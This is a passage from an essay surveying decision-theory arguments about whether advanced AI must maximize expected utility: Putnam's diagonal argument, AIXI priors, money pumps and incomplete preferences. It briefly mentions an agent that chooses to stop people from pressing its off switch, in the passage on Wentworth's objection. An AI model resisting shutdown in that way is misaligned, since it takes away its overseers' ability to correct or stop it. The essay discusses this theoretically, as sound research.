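Ngo considers his views closest to those of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at theories and try to refute them. A comment on *Is P(doom) meaningful*, a discussion about putting a probability on an AI catastrophe, lists some ways Popper's view differs from Bayesianism. For Popper, evidence never positively justifies a theory, and refutation does not come in degrees. Several theories can also be the leading ones at once, because no number measures how well the evidence confirms each one. Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, his best-known living advocate, also require theories to explain things as well as predict them.

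Vaden Masrani applies these ideas to decisions in *The Credence Assumption*. He points out that Cox's theorem applies only to people who agree to represent each belief by a single number. Anyone can escape its conclusion by rejecting that assumption, so Masrani denies that the conclusion is a law like the limit on the speed of travel, which holds whatever people assume. He uses expected utility when he plays poker, but makes important decisions by brainstorming, asking for advice and inviting criticism.

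Masrani also goes too far in claiming that Dutch book arguments disappear along with the credence assumption. Wald's complete class theorem compares plans by their results and does not require the agent to have credences. An agent without credences can still follow a dominated plan and do worse as a result.

A better argument, which Masrani attributes to Deutsch, is that making a decision involves creating new options as well as choosing among existing ones. An agent might have to choose between plan A, which yields 10 in one state and nothing in the other, and plan B, which does the reverse. Expected utility theory can rank these plans. It can also rank a third plan that yields 6 in both states, once somebody thinks of it, but it offers no method for thinking of it. A Bayesian might treat further thought as another action with an expected utility, but to calculate that utility, the agent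 would have to estimate the value of ideas it hasn't had yet.

Masrani wouldn't want a perfect decision rule even if one existed. He imagines a device behind the ear that issues perfect instructions every ten seconds, and asks whether you would always obey it. He hopes you wouldn't, because obedience would end critical thinking. A defender of expected utility could answer that a device perfect by your own values would account for how much you value thinking for yourself.

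### Laws and tools

Other critics think of methods of reasoning as tools. The writer David Chapman describes rationality as a "bag of tricks" that suit some situations better than others. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a defender of frequentism complains that Bayesian epistemology ignores limits on computation. He would rather evaluate particular algorithms than ask how people should think.

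Yudkowsky replies in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* that a law can set the standard even when people solve the problem with a tool. Every maze that has a way out has a shortest route, whether or not anyone can find it. A walker with a poor memory should keep one hand on the left wall, which works if walls connect the entrance to the exit. If the maze's owner truthfully says that the shortest route turns right, this walker may still be wise to turn left, because switching walls could leave them circling an isolated block forever. Knowing that a shorter route exists only shows them that there is room for improvement, though it might inspire someone to write an app that maps the maze.

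Yudkowsky also compares Bayes' rule to the limit on the efficiency of heat engines. No engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn more than half the heat it absorbs into work. This limit applies to every real engine, though none reaches it. Yudkowsky thinks Bayes' rule similarly limits how much anyone can learn from an observation. The defender of laws in his essay leaves a little room for something better, saying that people are unlikely to find an update superior to the Bayesian one without "a great deal of fundamental math research and maybe not at all".

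The limit on learning depends on the agent's prior, as the earlier coin example shows. An agent started with a credence of 0.2 that a coin was two-headed, saw one head and moved to one third. Suppose its score is the natural logarithm of the credence it gives to the truth, so that scores closer to zero are better. By the agent's own estimate, the expected score is −0.64 for a credence of one third and −0.69 for a credence of one half, so it should stay at one third. But if the coin came from a bag in which half the coins are two-headed, the average score is −0.87 for one third and −0.69 for one half, so the agent would have done better on average to break Bayes' rule and move to one half.

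Yudkowsky's reply therefore refutes the objection that an ideal must be wrong because nobody can carry it out, but it doesn't show that one prior, or one usable method, is best in every environment.

### A sequence that defeats any rule

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that there can be no cleverest possible learning machine. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. Putnam thought a correct definition would amount to a design for such a machine. Sterkenburg explains Putnam's reasoning in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

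The machine would have to run on a computer and eventually learn every computable pattern. It has learned the pattern in a sequence of 0s and 1s when its credence in the correct next bit rises above 0.5 and stays there.

Take any computable prediction rule and calculate its credence that the first bit will be 1. If this is above 0.5, make the first bit 0. Otherwise, make it 1. Then show the rule that bit, calculate its credence for the next one, and continue in the same way.

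For example, under a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the credence that the next bit will be 1 is the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two.

| Position | Credence that the bit is 1 | Actual bit | Credence in the actual bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
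| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence alternates, yet Laplace's rule never gives the actual next bit a credence above one half. Someone could add alternation to the rule, but the same construction would then produce another sequence that the improved rule predicts badly. That sequence would also be computable, and a second program could predict it perfectly by running the improved rule and using its credences to work out each next bit.

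In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that can learn every computable pattern, and Leonid Levin later made it mathematically rigorous. It avoids Putnam's proof because no computer can run it exactly. A program can only approximate its probabilities from below, and can't calculate how close its estimates are. Sterkenburg concludes that this isn't good enough. Making a prediction requires dividing one of these probabilities by another. As the estimate of the divisor rises, the ratio falls, so the program can no longer approximate the ratio from below, and Putnam's proof applies again.

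Putnam believed that scientists escape the problem because they rely on theories that people propose. At any time, they can use the earliest proposed theory that fits all the data so far. If the true pattern is computable and somebody eventually proposes it, scientists will settle on it. Sterkenburg answers that Bayesians are in the same position, since they also succeed if the true hypothesis is on their list. Any specific method needs a definite source of hypotheses, and if a computer can generate them, some computable sequence will defeat the method. This also applies to Popper's program of guessing and refuting, at least if a computer could carry it out.

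### A world that punishes the agent's choice

A similar construction works for actions. Suppose a predictor reads every agent's program and pays $1 million to each agent that doesn't maximize expected utility. Agents that maximize it get nothing, whatever they choose. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an agent can earn the million by having the right policy. Another predictor could penalize any other framework in the same way, including one that nobody has discovered yet.

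The predictor can also punish an action instead of a program. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) does this to AIXI, Hutter's ideal Bayesian agent. It describes a world in which the first action AIXI would choose leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. An agent that knew it was in this world would choose differently, but one that gives this world too little credence at the start can't recover after its first action.

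### Why optimality can mean so little

Leike and Hutter also proved that if all computable environments count as possible, no policy dominates any other, so even a policy of doing nothing is undominated. Any two different policies P and Q must act differently after some shared history. One can then describe a world that produces this history and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts like P, and 0 forever to any other. P does better than Q in that world, so Q doesn't dominate P.

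The complete class theorem counts against some non-Bayesian plans because they are dominated. But no plan is dominated when every computable world is a possible state, so dominance is a useful test for defenders of the standard framework only after someone has narrowed down which worlds matter.

One measure of intelligence averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI also maximizes this measure, but only if both use the same prior. If the priors differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

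The most striking example is an agent with a **dogmatic prior**, which makes it stick to almost any policy because it believes that leaving would probably be disastrous. The agent gives 99% credence to a world where leaving the policy leads to a reward of 0 forever, and 1% to its ordinary beliefs. If rewards run from 0 to 1, leaving has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the agent will stay as long as it expects more than that from staying. Both sets of beliefs make the same predictions while it stays, so its observations never reduce the 99%.

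Even while following Bayes' rule perfectly, such an agent might get only every third bit right in a prediction task, while a program that guessed at random would get half the bits right.

The result has exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred by the threat of low rewards later, and AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences when it is this short-sighted. Bayesian agents also do well in the long run in a certain class of environments where no mistake is permanent, provided that they plan further and further ahead over time.

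Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. An agent called BayesExp approaches the best possible average performance whatever its prior, but Leike and Hutter warn that it must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent could also meet this standard by getting caught in a trap, because it would then perform as well as any agent could in that trap. Ten years later, Wyeth and Hutter still described objective optimality as difficult to prove for universal agents.

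### What could still be better

Putnam's argument rules out a computable method that is best in every environment. It leaves open whether one method is better than the others in the world we inhabit. Each bad sequence is built to defeat a particular rule, and nature has no obvious reason to produce it. (An opponent who could read an agent's program might.)

Carnap made a similar point in reply to Putnam. Putnam's example of a pattern was a law that makes the objects at prime-numbered positions red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish this law, so an adequate method should be able to as well. Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to consider only laws under which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it. If Carnap is right about our world, a method could be better than its rivals in it and still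 fail on Putnam's sequences.

The superior alternative in Yudkowsky's caveat could be a method of that kind, so these results don't show that he is wrong to allow for one. They also don't favor such a method over the standard framework, because any computable alternative would have bad sequences too.

A Bayesian can also accept everything Putnam proved and say that agents in different environments need different priors within the same framework. To show that no framework is best, a critic would need cases where agents should differ in how they update or choose, not only in their priors. The trap experiment with infra-Bayesian agents isn't such a case. Their caution helped only in risky worlds, but a greedy Bayesian with the right prior had a median regret at least as low as theirs in both kinds of world.

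## Whether avoiding sure losses requires maximizing expected utility

The view that no better framework is possible requires that every departure from expected utility theory disadvantage the agent in some way. If an agent can break the theory's rules without ever suffering a sure loss, the theorems don't rule out rival theories. The dispute is mostly about two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, independence and completeness.

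### The Allais switch

In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. This violates independence, because the second choice is the same as the first except that a coin toss decides whether they play.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky builds a game around a switch. Setting A gives the certain $1 million and setting B gives the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and the experimenter then tosses a coin. On heads the subject gets nothing, and on tails the subject plays the gamble the switch is set to. The subject can pay a penny to throw the switch before the toss, and another penny to throw it back after the toss.

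| Plan | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | Nothing | $1 million |
| Throw it to B and leave it there | Lose 1 cent | 90% chance of $5 million, less 1 cent |
| Throw it to B, then back to A after tails | Lose 1 cent | $1 million, less 2 cents |

A typical subject follows the third plan, paying one penny before the toss and another after tails. This plan is worse than the first however the coin lands.

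Yudkowsky considers two excuses, that certainty can help people plan and that people may enjoy feeling certain. He replies that the subject has only a minute, which is too short to plan anything important. He grants that enjoying certainty doesn't fit into expected utility theory, but doubts that a minute of comfort is worth millions of dollars. He thinks subjects should ask whether the extra $4 million would improve their lives at least one-ninth as much as the first $1 million, and then choose the same way in both cases.

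Allais drew the opposite lesson. Mongin (2019) emphasizes in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant his example as an argument about how a rational person chooses, not as a report of how people actually behave. If Allais was right, the subjects' preferences may be reasonable, and the question is whether an agent can have them without losing the two cents.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent can avoid the third plan in two ways. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices. It foresees that it would throw the switch back after tails, so it leaves the switch at A and pays nothing. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best at the start and sticks to it. It pays one cent to move the switch to B, which it wanted to do anyway, and never pays to move it back. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen credits resolute choice to Edward McClennen (1990) and notes that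 AI alignment researchers discuss an informal version as "updatelessness". Infra-Bayesianism also leads to this idea.

A resolute agent can have a consistent theory of its own. One example is risk-weighted expected utility, from the philosopher Lara Buchak. If a gamble has two possible outcomes and p is the probability of the better one, its value is:

u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

The function r reflects how much the agent cares about a chance of doing better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a cautious agent, r(p) is lower than p. For example, suppose r(p) = p / (2 − p), and let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2.

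| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain $1 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% chance of $5 million | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 50% chance of $1 million | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 45% chance of $5 million | 0.54 | 0.35 |

An expected utility maximizer with these utilities goes for the $5 million both times. The risk-weighted agent makes the Allais choices.

Foresight alone would not protect this agent. Suppose the experimenter also offers, for two cents, to set the switch to B and lock it there. A sophisticated agent accepts because it knows it wouldn't leave an unlocked switch alone. It ends up a cent poorer than if it had paid one cent for the unlocked switch and left it at B. A resolute agent does that, so it avoids a dominated plan in both games.

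Defenders of independence answer that a resolute agent must act against its own preferences. After tails, it prefers the certain $1 million to the 90% chance of $5 million, and it could have the million for a cent. It refuses because of a plan it made when heads was still possible. Another agent with the same preferences, who found the switch at B only after the toss, would pay the cent. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a 2022 book on money pumps, excludes such differences by relying on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.

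Resolute choice also departs less from expected utility as plans get longer. Suppose a risk-weighted agent expects 100 separate offers of either the certain $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million, and that the utilities add up. Always taking the certain million yields a utility of 100. Always gambling yields 108 on average and rarely less than 100, with a risk-weighted value of about 106.5. An agent that planned for all the offers at once would therefore gamble every time, as an expected utility maximizer would. Its caution could still change its choice when a decision was rare and the stakes were large.

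But neither answer shows that a resolute agent suffers a sure loss. Avoiding sure losses requires independence only if the agent must also ignore what can no longer happen, and resolute agents reject that condition.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap, meaning that it has no preference between two options and still has none after one of them gets slightly better. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, they would choose the egg once it came with an extra dollar, but if they had a preferential gap, they would still have no preference.

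This person may well prefer an egg with a dollar to the same egg without one. A skeptic might reply that the person is nearly indifferent between the egg and the album and that a dollar is too little to matter, but near-indifference doesn't explain why the dollar matters when the alternative is the same egg and not when it is an album.

In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) worked out what remains of a standard theory without completeness. A set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, then represents the agent's preferences. The agent resembles a committee that prefers one option to another only if all its members do.

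The standard money pump for completeness uses three options: the egg (A), the album (B), and the egg with a dollar less (A−). The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either A or A−. It starts with A.

1. It can keep A or swap it for B.
2. If it took B, it can keep B or swap it for A−.

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences. But if the agent makes both, it follows a dominated strategy, because it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. This is so even though it knew about both offers in advance. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

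Thornley points out that this pump doesn't force the agent to lose. The agent with the egg has no reason to make either swap, whereas the traveler who went in circles by taxi had a reason to pay for every ride. The agent can protect itself with a simple policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A, it will refuse A− and keep B.

The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that they are transitive and the agent can foresee its options and its own choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z. Under the policy, it must choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw being left with only Y and Z would have taken X.

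The policy violates Gustafsson's principle, because the choice between B and A− depends on whether the agent once had A. But it is less demanding than resolute choice, which may require an agent to take an option it likes less. Thornley's agent uses its history only when it has no preference between the options.

### What the theorems assume

Thornley concludes that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems derive expected utility from axioms that don't refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem restrict an agent's beliefs, but not its preferences among outcomes.

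Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated plans, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. The payoffs of 10, 6 and 4 in the earlier example made sense only because the agent could compare every outcome with every other. Gustafsson's arguments for the remaining axioms also assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences can resist those arguments too.

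Some defenders of coherence arguments complain that this definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. Yudkowsky uses the term more broadly, so the Dutch book theorem and Wald's theorem both qualify, even if neither establishes all of expected utility theory. This is a fair complaint about terminology. But *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also makes the stronger claim that not looking like an expected utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". Thornley's argument counts against that claim under either definition.

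### Petersen's result

Petersen formalizes the case for incomplete preferences. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never in fact accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The money pump with the egg can show only that an agent with incomplete preferences is not opportunistic.

Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and breaks ties using its earlier judgments. In the egg example, a plan that ends with A− was unacceptable at the start because the agent could keep A. So when the agent later has to choose between B and A−, it keeps B.

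Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule are opportunistic under these assumptions:

- The decision tree is finite, and the agent's preferences stay the same throughout.
- The agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it likes every option at least as much as the next and likes at least one of them more. This is weaker than transitivity.
- The agent has precise credences, which he assumes to keep the analysis simple.
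- The agent knows the structure of the tree, including the chance events in it.

If the agent looks ahead and picks a plan at each step, the result also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This requirement excludes some decision problems that involve predictors. If the agent instead works backwards from its own future choices, the result holds without this requirement and covers a version of Newcomb's problem.

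An agent could pass all these tests and still gradually become an expected utility maximizer. Each time it turns down an option, the rule restricts what it may choose later, and these restrictions might eventually fill all the gaps in its preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. He and Eric Chen reply that what an agent happens to choose is different from what it has to choose. They describe a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have walked the other way.

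That reply is a conceptual argument, and it covers agents that know what choices are coming. For agents that don't, Petersen proves some limits on trammelling, though the proofs leave out chance events. If new choices involve only options the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. If new options appear, trammelling can occur between some options, but not between all of them. Suppose an agent can compare eggs with eggs and albums with albums, but no egg with any album. Its choice between the best egg and the best album will always be arbitrary.

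John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that Petersen's rule moves all the trammelling to the start. The agent somehow picks a plan and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Nobody knows beforehand which complete preferences it will follow, but Wentworth thinks the resulting behavior is what matters. For example, suppose developers want an agent with no preference about whether people press its off switch. If the agent chooses at the start to stop people from pressing it, knowing that it chose arbitrarily would not reassure the developers much.

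Wentworth gets some support from the earlier result that an undominated group choice maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, because an agent with gaps in its preferences resembles a committee. An observer who sees the agent carry out one plan can therefore describe it as maximizing such a sum. The observer could detect the gaps only by restarting the agent and seeing it choose a different plan.

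### Gambles and gaps

Gaps create a further difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a committee of two can choose either a safe option, which each member values at 4, or a coin toss between two prizes. One prize is worth 10 to the first member and nothing to the second, and the other is the reverse. Both members expect 5 from the coin toss, so the committee prefers it to the safe option. Yet the committee doesn't prefer either prize to the safe option, because the member who values that prize at nothing objects.

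*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance, which allows an agent to prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with independence if an agent has incomplete preferences over a sufficiently rich set of options. An agent that gives up completeness may therefore have to choose between two plausible principles, independence and Negative Dominance.

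*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) examines a principle that raises a related puzzle. Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that offers better prizes with the same chances. Suppose one ticket wins the egg plus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails, while another wins the album on heads and the egg on tails. The first ticket offers better prizes with the same chances, so the agent should prefer it. But however the coin lands, the agent will have no preference between what the two tickets win. Neither puzzle is a money pump, but both show that a theory for agents with gaps in their preferences needs more than a rule for avoiding sure losses.

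### Whether an agent gains by closing its gaps

Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. In their example, two people share a pizza, and each can veto any change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't agree on how anchovy compares with either.

A commitment could help, as in this example with made-up numbers. Half the time, the pair start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. If they swap, there is a 50% chance that someone will offer them pepperoni for the anchovy. The other half of the time, they start with anchovy and can swap it for mushroom. With vetoes, they never trade. Suppose they commit instead to accepting every swap in the first case and half the swaps in the second.

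| Final pizza | With vetoes | With the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 50% | 25% |
| Anchovy | 50% | 50% |
| Pepperoni | 0% | 25% |

The chance of anchovy stays the same, and a quarter of the total probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which both people prefer. After committing, the pair behave like one person who likes pepperoni best and is indifferent between the other two.

Thornley replies that the vetoes, rather than the gaps in the agent's preferences, cause the loss. If an agent knows that swapping mushroom for anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, it can make the swap without first completing its preferences. If the second offer is uncertain, the agent can treat the swap as a gamble and apply the same policy. He thinks Wentworth and Lorell have shown only that a farsighted designer may want to complete the preferences of a shortsighted agent.

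Even the designer has a reason to do so only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose a shortsighted agent faces one of two situations. In one, it gets a better version of A only by choosing B first, and in the other it gets a better version of B only by choosing A first. If the situations are equally likely, the agent misses the better version half the time, whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or picks at random. If the first situation is 60% likely, always choosing B reduces the chance of missing out to 40%.

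Wentworth responds that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, and that small decision trees hide this by treating most trades as impossible. He also notes that in Thornley's examples the agent never gains from keeping its gaps and is indifferent to closing them. Thornley accepts this as a serious limitation. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to keep that preference, because losing it could lead it to choose Y. An agent with a gap between X and Y loses nothing by its own standards if it starts to prefer X. Thornley mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that such agents will often prefer to keep their gaps, but wasn't convinced by a short version of it.

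An agent can therefore have gaps in its preferences without being bound to suffer sure losses. But it may have little reason to resist if training or a designer closes those gaps, or to keep them if closing them is convenient.

### A theorem without trades

Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) models an agent that moves from state to state, with no bookmakers or trades. The current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and only the final state has value.

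Suppose the agent can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is. If it starts in X, it could have moved to Y, so staying is optimal only if X is worth at least as much as Y. By the same reasoning, staying in Y is optimal only if Y is worth at least as much as X. This holds for every pair, so always staying put is optimal only if all final states are equally good. More generally, the theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in this trivial sense as those whose choices contradict each other, directly or through a chain, across all the final states.

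An agent with gaps can fall into this group. In three separate situations, it might choose A over B, B over A+ (a slightly better A), and A+ over A. If A, B and A+ are the only final states, their values would have to satisfy A ≥ B ≥ A+ ≥ A, so all three would be equal.

Wentworth says that coherence is about revealed preferences, the preferences an agent's choices display, whatever is going on inside it. Thornley's side can accept the theorem and deny that it shows a loss. In each of the three situations, the agent got something at least as acceptable to it as what it turned down. Its behavior doesn't maximize any interesting set of values, but that is what having incomplete preferences means. The theorem also covers only cases without uncertainty, and Wentworth says that its proof fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in. He expects the general lesson to hold under uncertainty too,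 but the theorem doesn't derive probabilities.

### Whether AI will avoid exploitation

Even flawless money pumps for every axiom of expected utility theory would not show that AI systems will avoid being exploited by them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines this step in the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. He also points out that nobody has constructed a money pump for continuity, the axiom that rules out abrupt reversals of preference.

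The closest substitute involves an agent that violates continuity because it considers some outcome too terrible to risk. It will pay a penny to avoid any chance of that outcome, however small. The payment isn't a sure loss, because it reduces the agent's risk, though it may look foolish. Bales gives the example of an AI system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people.

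Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He suspects that the money pump works when the aim is to predict how AI systems will behave, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

He doubts that AI systems will avoid every kind of exploitation. Company boards face strong competition, but many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the danger of exploitation is small or the benefits outweigh it.

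A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the means. Such a person could often cheat the agent in other ways, for example by lying to it, and coherent preferences would offer no protection. (Yudkowsky's taxi example needs no swindler, and Bales grants that ordinary events can exploit an agent too. He thinks this justifies only limited protection.)

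Coherence also has drawbacks. Becoming coherent takes effort that could go into other skills, such as understanding financial markets, and exactly maximizing expected utility over a detailed model of the world takes too much computation. An AI system with cyclic preferences might even have a reason not to build a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences might give up C and pay to get A, which the original system would consider worse.

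Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often face. This conclusion leaves open how close they will get.

### What would settle the rest

The known money pumps do not show that every agent that avoids sure losses must maximize expected utility. A resolute agent can violate independence without sure losses, and an agent with Thornley's policy can do the same with completeness, as long as they can foresee their options and let the past affect their choices. The theorems therefore rule out such agents only with a further premise, such as Gustafsson's principle. Defenders of that principle would need to support it without assuming expected utility theory.

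Avoiding sure losses doesn't make a framework superior, however, since an agent that maximizes expected utility can avoid them too. Supporters of incomplete preferences also need to show that such preferences are useful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that they are, at least in an AI system that assists a person with competing values. Developers usually collect data on human preferences by making people choose between two options without letting them answer that the options are incomparable, which can make a fully rational person look less than rational. The paper recommends giving up completeness in such cases and measuring payoffs along several dimensions. This is a reason to represent people's preferences as incomplete, but it doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences would be better at achieving its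 own goals.

The main thing missing from Petersen's work is a proof covering agents that face both unforeseen options and chance events. It would also help to compare the burden of remembering every rejected option with the burden of closing preferential gaps, because a bounded agent can't keep unlimited records. Finally, researchers could train agents to have these gaps, give them long tasks with trades they couldn't foresee, and check whether the gaps persist as the agents improve. If the agents kept their gaps and did as well as agents with complete preferences, Wentworth and Lorell's argument would be much weaker.

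## Whether people could foresee incoherence from an unknown framework

If a better framework exists and an advanced AI system finds it, the system would be incoherent by Bayesian standards. Yudkowsky rejects the hope that people could then outwit it, for example by selling it taxi rides in a circle. He remarks on Arbital that people would have to know the better framework, and that it would have to lead to something like the taxi loop.

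### Why the existence of a rival predicts so little

People could know that an agent departs from expected utility theory without knowing in which direction. The cautious risk-weighted agent makes the Allais choices, taking the certain $1 million in the first pair of gambles and the chance of $5 million in the second. Another agent might give extra weight to a chance of doing better, with r(p) = 2p − p², and assign a utility of 1 to $1 million and 1.05 to $5 million.

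| Gamble | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|
| Certain $1 million | 1.00 |
| 90% chance of $5 million | 1.04 |
| 50% chance of $1 million | 0.75 |
| 45% chance of $5 million | 0.73 |

This agent makes the opposite choices. Both agents violate independence, so someone who knew only that an agent violated it could not predict which pair of choices it would make. Someone who knew only that the agent used some better framework would know even less, because that framework might keep independence and break a different rule.

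Even people who know a framework may be able to predict only harmless violations. Anyone who has read about infra-Bayesianism can predict the agent's non-Bayesian choices about the urn, but unlike the traveler in the taxi loop, the agent loses nothing by making them.

A superior framework would rarely lead to such a loop, since regularly wasting what the agent values would count against calling it superior. It might still lead to one in a few odd situations and make up for the loss elsewhere, but people would need to know which situations those were to exploit them.

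### What people can work out, the agent can too

Yudkowsky has a more general reason for expecting people to fail to foresee an advanced agent's incoherence. If a violation of coherence is simple enough and takes little enough computation for people to predict, the agent can also compute it in advance and remove it. If the violation is large enough for people to care about, it harms the agent enough to be worth removing. He thinks practical conclusions should rest on this argument rather than on the still incomplete theory of bounded Bayesian reasoning. He advises against predicting that advanced agents in general will be incoherent in any visible, specific way.

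Whatever its framework, an agent can still compute what people can compute, but it has a reason to remove a violation only if it sees the violation as a loss, which depends on the framework. An infra-Bayesian agent, for example, would see nothing to repair in its choices about the urn. So if a rival framework exists, people can be less sure that an agent will remove a given violation, but they still can't tell which violations it will keep.

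Similarly, a chess player facing a much stronger program can predict the likely result but can't reliably predict the program's moves. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. This figure depends only on the difference between the ratings, so anyone can calculate it without foreseeing any moves. A weaker player who could reliably foresee the program's moves could play them and be just as strong. For the same reason, the weaker player can't base a plan on the program making a particular blunder. If the program gives up its queen for no visible reason, a trap is more likely than a mistake.

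The chess analogy is limited, because chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas users of different frameworks may not. Also, someone who has studied a chess program closely may know a type of position that it evaluates wrongly, and so be able to predict specific mistakes. Researchers have found predictable flaws in some strong systems. But such predictions require knowledge of the system, and believing that a better way to play exists is not enough to make them.

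Yudkowsky notes that his argument also assumes that if people can't predict any specific violation of coherence, they should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. He says he doesn't yet see a relevant case where this assumption fails, but admits that it could. The assumption is reasonable for a single prediction but risky for a long series of them. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of violating coherence in each of 1,000 independent situations. A prediction of coherent behavior has a 99.9% chance of being right in each situation, but the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. Someone who needs the agent to be coherent every time therefore shouldn't treat it as coherent just because nobody can predict when a violation will happen.

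### Predicting, recognizing and explaining a violation

Predicting a violation, recognizing it when it happens, and identifying its cause require different knowledge, so people may recognize a violation that they couldn't predict or can't explain.

| Task | What the observer needs | In the taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a violation | The agent's framework, or a specific flaw in its design | Knowing beforehand that the agent will pay for all three rides |
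| Recognizing a violation afterwards | A record of its choices and a list of what it cares about | Seeing three receipts and knowing that the agent cares only about money and where it is |
| Telling a violation from an ordinary mistake | Evidence of how the agent came to make those choices | Finding out whether the agent takes the trip again after seeing the receipts |

Recognizing incoherence is usually much easier than predicting it. For example, an observer can add up three taxi fares without any idea of how the agent plans its trips.

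To tell a mistake from a consequence of the agent's framework, an observer could give the agent more time to think, or show it the conflict between its choices. Mistakes caused by limited computing power should then become rarer, while choices that follow from the framework should persist, because the agent has no reason to regret them. But persistence doesn't prove that the agent has a different framework, because a defect that training failed to remove and that the agent can't see would also persist.

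### Whether behavior alone can be incoherent

Rohin Shah's objection casts doubt on whether people could even recognize a violation. He argues that any behavior maximizes the expectation of some utility function. One of his examples is a robot that only twitches. An observer can assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of what the robot does and 0 to every other history, which makes everything the robot did optimal by that standard.

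*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this and extends it to every object in the universe. It argues that what matters is whether modeling something as an expected utility maximizer is a good idea. If it is, the thing's behavior will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model.

A good model, unlike an empty one, helps to predict what will happen next. Suppose the robot has twitched 20 times, each time to the left or the right. Shah's method supplies a utility function for any record of twitches, so it will supply one whether the next twitch is to the left or the right. It therefore doesn't help to predict that twitch. By contrast, assuming that a chess program is trying to win helps to predict its moves in positions that nobody has seen before.

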